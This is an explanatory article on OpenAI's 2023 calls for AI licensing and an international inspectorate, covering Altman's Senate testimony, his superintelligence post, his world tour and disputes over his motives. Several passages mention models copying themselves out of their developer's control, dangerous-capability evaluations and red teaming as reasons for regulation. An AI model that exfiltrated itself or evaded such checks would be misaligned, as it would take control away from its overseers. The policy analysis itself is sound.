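# OpenAI's 2023 calls for AI licensing and an international oversight agency

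## The licensing proposal in Altman's Senate testimony

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United States Senate subcommittee that anyone building the most powerful AI models should need a licence, and that a new federal agency should issue and revoke the licences. Six days later, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that much more advanced AI would probably also need an international inspectorate. People have argued ever since over whether OpenAI wanted these rules or the goodwill and market position that asking for them might bring. That argument depends on exactly what Altman proposed, and the firmness of his proposal varied between his writing, his prepared statement and his answers to senators.

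### OpenAI in the spring of 2023

OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 with the stated aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that a nonprofit charity fully controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, that binding commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and that everything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity. Microsoft supplied capital and supercomputers but had no seat on the board. It had invested in 2019 and 2021 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023.

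OpenAI "rocketed to public attention" after it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022, Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. The same month, an open letter asked AI developers for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written in his style. He said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and now faced the same choice with AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University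 who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the technology's reliability.

### What Altman asked for

In his written testimony, Altman cautiously suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. Licensing would require a developer to get a permit before building or releasing a model, while registration would only require the developer to notify an authority that the model exists. Because the wording allowed either, a register of powerful models, plus some incentive to follow safety standards, would have been enough to meet the written proposal.

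Altman wanted the standards to require internal and external testing before release, and publication of the results. The government would convene what he called multi-stakeholder processes, in which a broad range of experts and organisations would write the tests and disclosure rules and keep revising them. He did not want Congress to fix the details in law, because the field changes too quickly. He did not say who would make the final decision if the experts disagreed.

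In his opening statement at the hearing, Altman changed the wording slightly. He said the government "might consider" "a combination of licensing and testing requirements", and no longer mentioned registration. During questioning, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this."

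Altman gave the firmest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He would also write safety standards based on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, and require models to pass them before release. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

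Altman's answer to Kennedy was blunter than his written testimony, which is unsurprising because Kennedy had asked for specifics and had just pressed Montgomery hard for hers. The two statements also differ in substance. The written testimony does not mention a new domestic agency, and the answer to Kennedy rules out registration alone. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its 2023 position has to decide which statement represents it.

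OpenAI continued to discuss regulation in writing after the hearing. In one of his follow-up questions, Kennedy asked what Congress should weigh most when drafting an AI law. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, began his reply of 22 June with the laws already in force. He wrote that any new statute would join a "complex legal and policy landscape", that many existing laws already covered OpenAI's products, and that people working on policy in medicine, education and employment had started to adapt their own rules. In July, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) dealt with frontier models, the most capable general models existing at a given time. Academics and policy researchers wrote it with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

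### One model, from threshold to withdrawal

Altman's answers to the senators fit together well enough to show how licensing would apply to a company planning a model well beyond GPT-4, though he never gave them a full example himself.

A company would first have to find out whether its model needs a licence. Under a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used in training, the company would know before it started, because it has to plan and pay for the computation in advance. If the law instead used a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, the company could only make an educated guess until the model existed.

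Altman's proposal also included safety tests, and he gave Kennedy the example of testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI had already tried something similar with GPT-4. It spent more than six months evaluating the model before release, and according to Altman it had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, make a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions. It also brought in outside experts for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4, so the first official tests might well have resembled the company's own.

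Independent auditors would then compare the results with the standard. Altman imagined numerical pass marks, "percentages of performance on question X or Y". OpenAI said at the time that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. That figure shows how often the model declines, but a dangerous capability evaluation is supposed to find out what the model could do if it didn't decline, and Altman offered no pass mark for that kind of evaluation.

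If the model passed, the agency would grant the licence and the company could release the model, but rules would still apply afterwards. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether the law should forbid a capability itself or only the harmful act. Altman said both, because he believed in "defense in depth", with limits on what a released model is able to do and on what it actually does. A company that stopped complying could lose its licence. Graham asked whether the prospect of going out of business would be a good incentive, and Altman agreed: "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

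Withdrawing OpenAI's licence would have been fairly easy to enforce, because the company kept its strongest models on its own and Microsoft's systems and sold access over the internet. It could have complied by switching off that service. A developer that had published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could not recall the copies other people had downloaded, and Altman did not say what losing a licence would mean for such a developer.

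Altman's testimony left unclear whether a company would need the licence to train a model or only to release it. The written testimony and the opening statement both cover "development and release". Altman told Kennedy that a model should pass its tests before it is deployed. Near the end of the hearing, however, he spoke to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, of "safety standards that a model needs to pass before training". Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so permission to train would have to rest on something else, such as the planned computation, the behaviour of the previous model or the developer's security. A check only at release would come too late to stop a model from copying itself out of the laboratory. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI saw nothing yet to make it afraid of the training process itself, but added that this "may happen".

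Altman mentioned testing by the company, the agency and outside experts, but did not say which of them would run the evaluations or who would accredit and pay the auditors. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, thought such schemes fail on this point. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

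### Where the line would fall

Ossoff also asked Altman how a law should define what it covers. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, though he wasn't sure it was the best. The threshold would have to come down over time, because more efficient algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Models with certain capabilities listed by Congress would fall under the licensing regime.

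When Ossoff asked for the list, Altman wanted to send one later. Pressed, he named a model that could help create novel biological agents and a model that can persuade, manipulate or influence what a person does or believes. Talking to reporters afterwards, in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*, he again mentioned the design of new pathogens, along with hacking into computer systems, as examples of "scary AI".

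The biological example works reasonably well as a legal threshold, because few models would meet it and biologists could at least begin to design a test. The persuasion example is too broad as Altman worded it, because almost any fluent chatbot can influence someone's beliefs to some degree. Taken literally, it would have covered GPT-4. Marcus had told the subcommittee about a recent paper, not yet peer reviewed, which reported that language models with built-in opinions shift their users' views. Altman himself had listed manipulation and "one-on-one" disinformation among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year.

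Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, told Altman she could not imagine a licensing scheme vast enough for the technology. He replied that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. For existing models he supported milder measures: labels on AI-generated images, disclosure when people are talking to a machine, published test results, and independent audits of accuracy. On this account the licence would have placed no immediate burden on anything OpenAI was selling in May 2023. Its effect depended on a threshold that nobody had defined, and on how soon a company's model crossed it.

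Altman also meant the same threshold to protect smaller developers. He told Ossoff that the law should not hold back startups, individual researchers or open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify. When Peter Welch of Vermont later asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China or someone else pulled ahead, and it might impose costs that a company like OpenAI could bear but a small one couldn't. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus added the danger of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

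Smaller developers would not be completely exempt. Altman said in the same answer that they would still have to "comply with things", since "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". He also did not clearly separate two criteria for requiring a license, the size of the company and the capability of the model. In 2023 the two gave nearly the same result, because only a handful of rich companies could afford to train a frontier model, as Altman told Cory Booker of New Jersey. The results would differ if training got cheaper. A startup or an open-source group that built a model able to help design a pathogen would meet the capability threshold he preferred, and would then face the licensing process he hoped to spare it.

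### The alternatives on offer

Montgomery, speaking for IBM, wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than models, an approach she called "precision regulation". The law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. It would also require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, and make companies assess the impact of their systems in high-risk uses, including by testing for bias. Existing regulators would enforce these rules, each in its own field. She said the approach was very consistent with the EU AI Act, which was then under negotiation. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so", but she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

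IBM's approach has the advantage of speed, since the regulators and many of the laws already exist. But when Chris Coons of Delaware objected that those regulators lacked both resources and legal powers, Montgomery agreed. Hirono observed that the same tool can write a joke or an election fraud, so a law that classifies AI by use is hard to apply to a general-purpose product. When Booker later asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a specialised, nimble agency, she answered, "Oh, absolutely." The approach also does little about the dangers Altman wanted licensing to address, such as a model copying itself to other computers, because that is not a use its developer chose.

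Marcus was closer to Altman and in some respects went further. He wanted a cabinet-level organisation devoted to AI, a safety review before wide release like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and a monitoring agency with the power to recall products already on the market. Developers would have to make a safety case, an argument to qualified outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. Unlike Altman, he repeatedly emphasised the number of people exposed as the trigger for regulation. He thought a company might be allowed to release a system to a million or ten million users without the same scrutiny, but not to 100 million. Such a rule would cover any sufficiently popular chatbot, however modest its abilities. Altman's licence would have exempted such a chatbot but stopped a dangerous model with only a thousand users.

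Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies for long, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said Congress could create a federal right of action letting anyone harmed by generative AI, such as by false medical advice, sue the developer, alone or in a class action. Congress could also state that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover generative AI. Altman, apparently puzzled, asked, "Can't people sue us?" He had already told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection, and he now said that clearer laws on liability and consumer protection would "definitely" be a good thing.

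Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade and that existing law leaves gaps, such as misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is enough to change how companies behave. This is partly true, but the threat works best when the harm is limited, the victim can trace it and the defendant can pay. Harm from false medical advice may meet those conditions, but harm from an engineered pathogen would not. Neither Altman nor Marcus asked Congress to choose between a right to sue and a licence, and it could have adopted both, since they would deal with different harms.

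Near the end of the hearing, Hawley described the pause letter as a call for a six-month halt to all further AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed and that the letter concerned only systems like GPT-5. He said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and mainly wanted to hold back mass release without a good safety case. Altman thought the letter framed the problem wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he objected that a pause measured in months gave nobody a way to decide what should happen when it ended, asking, "Do we pause for another six?" He wanted the decision to depend on whether a model met the standards, "not a calendar-clock pause". He did expect that OpenAI would some day find something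 it didn't understand and would have to stop.

Altman's position is coherent. It also required less of OpenAI at that moment than the letter calling for a pause did, though only slightly less if the company had no training run planned. Blumenthal and Booker rejected a pause for other reasons. Booker said nobody had the power to enforce one, and Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would carry on regardless. Blumenthal's objection also counts against a purely American licence. Altman had accepted this earlier in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, when he said that the United States should act first but that effective rules would need "something global", and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

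## The proposed international agency and Altman's world tour

Altman brought up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, in response to Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, who worried that even a great American agency could do nothing about what might "bombard us from outside the United States". Durbin asked Marcus how an international body could get authority over everyone. Marcus had proposed such a body in an essay for The Economist, but said the diplomacy was beyond his expertise. He thought companies would welcome common rules because training a separate model for each of some 190 countries would be very expensive.

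In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman then concedes that the idea "sounds naive" but gives three reasons it might still work: the supply chain for AI chips, the limited number of competitive GPUs (the processors that train large models), and "the power the US has over these companies". He did not explain the mechanism, but presumably he meant that Washington could make its safety standards a condition of supply, because a country that wants the best chips has to buy them from firms that Washington can regulate.

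That would give the United States considerable influence over most countries but less over China. Washington had already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so it would have had to offer to lift restrictions as well as threaten new ones.

### The plan of 22 May

Six days after the hearing, Altman developed the idea with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post on the company's website. They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They thought AI could conceivably outdo experts in most fields within ten years and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations.

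OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join. Or everyone could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement.

The yearly limit got half a sentence, which gave no rate or unit of measurement. The unit would be the harder of the two to choose. A limit on computation, for example, might allow the largest training run to double in size each year. If researchers also learned to get the same results from half the computation, the best model could improve as much as if its developer had used four times the computation. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem, but the parties would need a test of general capability that they all trusted and that developers could not train their models to pass. Rivals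 who privately agreed to slow down might also break competition law, so governments would probably have to approve the arrangement.

The three authors also expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computation, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements. They wrote that tracking computation and energy use "could go a long way" towards making this practical.

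Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the international authority's likely requirements, then individual countries would put them into law, and the authority itself would come last. The domestic licence that Altman had described to the Senate fits the second step. The post sets no trigger for moving from one step to the next, so a company could stay at the voluntary stage for years and still be following the plan.

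"Governance of superintelligence" also called for the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open research question. This limits what the agency could do at first, because inspectors can test a system against a safety standard only once someone knows what the standard should contain.

They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They said companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" should be exempt from such regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. Yet Altman had told Blumenthal the week before that independent audits of existing models' accuracy were "very important". The two positions are compatible if he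 meant audits that companies arrange themselves, but he had not said so.

"Governance of superintelligence" said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and admitted that OpenAI did not know how to organise this. Three days later the company offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in how to do it.

OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" gives two reasons for building superintelligence: its benefits and the difficulty of stopping it. The post argues that because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

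This argument fits poorly with the rest of the plan. An authority that supervises every project above a threshold must be able to find hidden projects, and a ban above the same threshold would need much the same detection. If tracking chips and electricity is good enough for supervision, it is hard to see why it would be hopeless for a ban. Defenders of the plan could reply that a ban is harder to maintain because it gives developers no lawful way to proceed and has to last indefinitely. That is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't show that only a ban requires surveillance.

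### How far the IAEA is a model

The IAEA began work in 1957 and has its headquarters in Vienna. Its inspectors enter a country with the government's consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign agreements that place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Each government keeps accounts of its material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then visit the sites, count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they installed on earlier visits.

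The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors look for missing nuclear material. The agency uses about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If its Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board reports the state to the United Nations Security Council. The agency can do little more than withdraw its assistance and suspend the state's privileges as a member. Sanctions are up to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them. The board reported North Korea in 2003, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

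The IAEA does not license reactors. A company that wants to build one applies to its national regulator. In the United States, that is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham had mentioned at the hearing. Several of the powers in OpenAI's plan therefore go well beyond the IAEA's.

| Power in OpenAI's plan | Nearest equivalent at the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspects nuclear material and sites, under an agreement with the state |
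| Require audits | Checks the state's accounts of its nuclear material |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Publishes safety standards and reviews a state's practice when invited |
| Restrict deployment | None; national regulators license reactors |
| Set levels of security | Publishes guidance; each state protects its own material |

The IAEA also deals with governments, whereas OpenAI's post places "any effort" above the threshold directly under the international authority. That looks more like a plan the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work and licensed the rest. The Soviet Union rejected it. The weaker IAEA followed in 1957, and the treaty that made its inspections routine came in 1970, 24 years after the American plan, whereas OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within ten years.

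States also received benefits in return for admitting inspectors. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. OpenAI's post offers no comparable incentive to countries without a leading AI company, though access to chips or to the models themselves might be one.

The comparison between computation and nuclear material is better than it first sounds, because very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in buildings that use enough electricity for outsiders to notice. An inspectorate could keep a register of large chip purchases and ask to see any data centre above a certain size, much as the IAEA tracks uranium from mine to reactor.

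But nuclear accounting works because nuclear material can't be copied. If a plant receives 100 kilograms and can show only 92, inspectors know to look for the other eight. A trained model is a file, so somebody can copy it onto a drive without leaving anything missing, and can run the copy on far fewer chips than it took to train. AI also has no fixed equivalent of the significant quantity. A bomb takes about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, but a compute threshold, as Altman had told Ossoff, would have to keep coming down.

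Inspectors would also have trouble telling what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre training a new model can look like one running an existing model for customers, so inspectors would need access to the operator's records or monitoring built into the chips. Work can also take place outside declared sites. After the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it reported. The agency then drew up an additional agreement giving inspectors wider access, but states may decline to sign it.

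Speaking in London two days after the post, Altman said he used to imagine building one extremely capable system but now expected billions or trillions of copies of useful tools, with superintelligence emerging partly from the science people would do with them (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*). An inspectorate that watches the largest training runs is well suited to overseeing a single system. If the danger instead comes from many copies of permitted models working at once, the inspectorate would also have to monitor how they are used, which is a much larger task.

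### The tour

Altman was already travelling when the post appeared. According to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023), he and his team visited 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks in May and June, meeting users, developers, and dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state. He went to Rio de Janeiro and Lagos and then to much of Europe, where he met leading politicians in Spain, France, Poland, Germany and Britain. Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI* reported that he also attended the Bilderberg meeting in Lisbon, a private conference of political and business leaders. He promoted OpenAI's products during the tour as well.

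On 24 May, Altman spoke to a packed 985-seat hall at University College London and asked for rules somewhere between the traditional European and American approaches. He hoped open-source AI would thrive, but thought global rules would be appropriate if someone "does crack the code and builds a superintelligence". He said the largest systems that might lead to superintelligence deserved at least as much care as nuclear material.

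About half a dozen protesters stood outside, one with a sign that read "Stop the suicide AGI race". Alistair Stewart, a graduate student who helped organise the protest, told Kahn that they wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers knew how to keep a superintelligent system from harming humanity. Altman came out to talk to them. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, told Perrigo that Altman understood their concerns but did not think the development could be stopped (*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). The post made the same argument, which did not persuade Futerman.

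The same day, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed national security, disinformation and existential threats, and also voluntary measures by the companies and ways for countries to cooperate on regulation, according to Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*.

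In June he travelled to the Middle East, stopping in Israel, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In Abu Dhabi on 6 June he mentioned the IAEA again and called AI an "existential risk", though he said the technology was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". He hoped the region would play a central part in the global discussion. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023) reported these remarks along with the Emirates' tight control of speech and the use of spyware against activists and journalists there. It also noted that a speaker before Altman came from a company tied to the country's national security adviser. An agency open to the whole world would have to include governments like that of the Emirates, which may be one reason OpenAI's post left decisions about speech to each country.

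The next day, in New Delhi, Altman said that if governments failed to act, OpenAI would try to get every company to cooperate. But Inc42's *Looking To Invest In Indian Startups* quoted him as saying "we can't get every company to cooperate", so OpenAI would work with those that were willing. He was frank about the weakness of this voluntary first step, since the company most likely to refuse may be the one that most needs inspecting.

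Reuters' *OpenAI against regulation of smaller AI startups* (2023) reported that he also told his Indian audience there should be "no regulation on smaller companies". This went further than his Senate testimony, where he said small companies would still have to comply with some rules. It also differed from the post, where the exemption depends on a model's capability, so a small company with a very capable model would lose it. Before meeting Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 8 June, Altman suggested that India lead the discussion of global rules when it hosted the G20 summit of major economies later that year.

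In Seoul on 9 June, before a meeting with President Yoon Suk Yeol, he again called for global cooperation on very powerful systems. On 10 June he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing. Zheng, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, quoted him as saying that China had some of the best AI talent in the world and that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds everywhere. He appealed to a shared interest in safety, whereas he had talked to the Senate about American power over the supply of chips. The Beijing audience was probably the tour's most important for the agency idea, because a global inspectorate without China would not cover one of the few countries able to build frontier models.

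In Tokyo on 12 June, Altman told students that he had begun the tour sceptical about near-term global cooperation on existential risk but now felt "quite optimistic we can get it done", Cyprus Mail (2023) reported. In its own summary of the tour, OpenAI more cautiously described the policymakers it met as "supportive of exploring a global framework", which committed none of them to inspections. Altman went on to Singapore the next day and was also due to visit Indonesia and Australia.

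### The remark about leaving the European Union

The best-known episode of the tour concerned the EU AI Act, which was already well advanced. The European Parliament's draft would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to train generative AI. Perrigo explained that its wording might also have classed large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have subjected them to further safety requirements.

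After the London talk on 24 May, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the law. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he told reporters, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed", but was more critical when he spoke to Reuters (2023), describing the current draft as "over-regulating". He said he had heard that legislators would soften it, and he suggested changing the definition of general-purpose AI, the law's term for models with many uses.

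Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, answered the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. Mukherjee and Coulter, in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, wrote that this reversed a threat. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the draft, told them that lawmakers should stand firm and that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way".

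Altman's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company with no plans to leave may still have to if it cannot obey the law. The Decoder (2023) thought he had only stated the obvious. But legislators had good reason to hear his remark about leaving as pressure, because he made it while they were still negotiating the text and while he was telling a news agency how they might change it. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had also been lobbying officials to weaken the law.

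His objection is consistent with the post of 22 May. The draft Act would have placed heavy duties on models OpenAI was already selling, and the post had asked governments to reserve such duties for much more capable systems. Because OpenAI's position depended on a capability threshold, the company could favour strict supervision above that threshold and oppose a strict law below it.

### How governments answered

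Within ten days of Sunak's meeting with Altman, British newspapers reported that Sunak was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. He took three proposals to Washington in June, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*: an international summit, a watchdog like the IAEA, and a research body linked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Only the summit came about. Governments, companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park, near London, in November 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI but did not create an inspectorate. Britain and the United States each announced a national institute to test advanced models.

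The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said on 12 June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. According to VOA, he added that he had no authority to create one, since that was up to the 193 member states. He could appoint a high-level advisory body, and said he would. In its final report, in September 2024, that body considered an international agency but did not recommend one for the time being, though it thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more acute.

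By late 2026 states had not created an IAEA for AI. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence and publish reports, and a regular Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy. A network of national AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, compares testing methods and runs joint exercises, but its members rely on national powers or companies' cooperation for access to models. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, leaves enforcement to the states that join.

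The AI Act, which Altman had criticised in London, gives the European Commission powers closer to those in OpenAI's plan. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, from August 2026 the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply only to models on the European market.

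## Arguments over motive: sincerity, regulatory capture and publicity

At the May hearing, Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's transcript. People have explained OpenAI's request in four main ways. Altman may have believed the risks were serious and wanted rules to reduce them. OpenAI may have wanted rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. It may have expected regulation anyway and tried to shape or delay it. Or the talk of catastrophe may have been publicity that made the product sound powerful and drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Several of these could be true at once, and Altman's reasons may have differed from those of OpenAI's investors or lobbyists.

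### What Altman said before he had a product

The best evidence for sincerity comes from 2015, when Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the United States and every other government to regulate its development. Dataconomy covered the sequel that March in *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

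Altman wanted a new agency because he thought the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work only on computers disconnected from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these measures would prevent anything except accidents.

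An agency, a threshold, checks on capability and outside review appear in both Altman's 2015 posts and his 2023 proposal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* compared the 2015 posts with OpenAI's principles and concluded that Altman "says what he believes". He did change his mind about one risk of regulation. In 2015 he thought a little regulation would not make American companies lose their lead, but in 2023 the first danger he named to Senator Welch was that an agency might let China move ahead.

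Altman's 2015 posts are weaker evidence that he was disinterested. He wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and wanted generous public funding for groups that complied. Less than three months later he was planning such a group himself. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to suggest that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He argued that nobody could stop the technology and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. He added that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

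A private email is better evidence of Altman's motives than his testimony, because he was not trying to impress senators, although he did have reason to impress Musk, who had been warning publicly about AI. In a second email, on 24 June, Altman proposed holding back a "regulation letter" until the new lab was under way, then releasing it with a note about the constraints the world needed (*OpenAI Email Archives*). He may have thought the letter would carry more weight coming from people who were building AI, or that it would help the lab. In either case, he was already planning the call for regulation and the launch of the lab together.

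Marcus said at the hearing that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him. Blumenthal sensed in Altman a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic", unlike that of other industries he had dealt with. Altman told Booker that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us" and on OpenAI's competitors, consistent with his request that regulatory pressure fall on OpenAI and Google.

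These impressions should count for little. Marcus came to doubt his own, writing in The Guardian in August 2024 that Altman had probably played him and the Senate. People who knew Altman far better had also struggled to read him. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever asked him in a message published by Internal Tech Emails, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals and said that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Both men evidently came to trust him enough to sign the superintelligence post with him, but if they could not tell what motivated him after nearly two years of working together, a senator could hardly judge it from one morning of testimony.

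### Rules that burden rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Marcus raised this concern at the hearing, warning of regulatory capture in which "we just keep out the little players". Blumenthal likewise warned of rules that "enable the big guys to get bigger". Hawley's doubts about an agency's independence concerned capture of the regulator itself.

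Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, made the accusation most persistently. In a written statement to the Senate, Ng accepted that some people who spread fears about AI were sincere, but said large companies had an interest in licensing that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He told The Australian Financial Review that licensing was a "massively, colossally dumb idea", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI.

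A hypothetical example shows how a licence could have this effect. Suppose compliance costs $5 million per model, whatever the model's size. That adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run. A developer spending $1 million on training would have to pay five times that amount to comply, and would presumably give up. If the law exempted training runs costing less than $50 million, the smaller developer would avoid the compliance cost.

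| Cost of the training run | Licence cost, no exemption | Licence cost, runs under $50 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 500% of training cost | None |
| $40 million | 12.5% | None |
| $60 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |

The exemption Altman asked for would therefore remove most of the harm to small developers, and critics who ignored it were attacking a cruder proposal than his. It would not help a well-funded challenger with a $60 million run, which would still pay a larger share than the leader. It would also give companies just below the threshold a reason to stay below it, because moving from a $49 million run to a $51 million one would cost $7 million more instead of $2 million. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be even worse off, because it would pay the same $5 million but could not recover the money by charging everyone who used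 the model.

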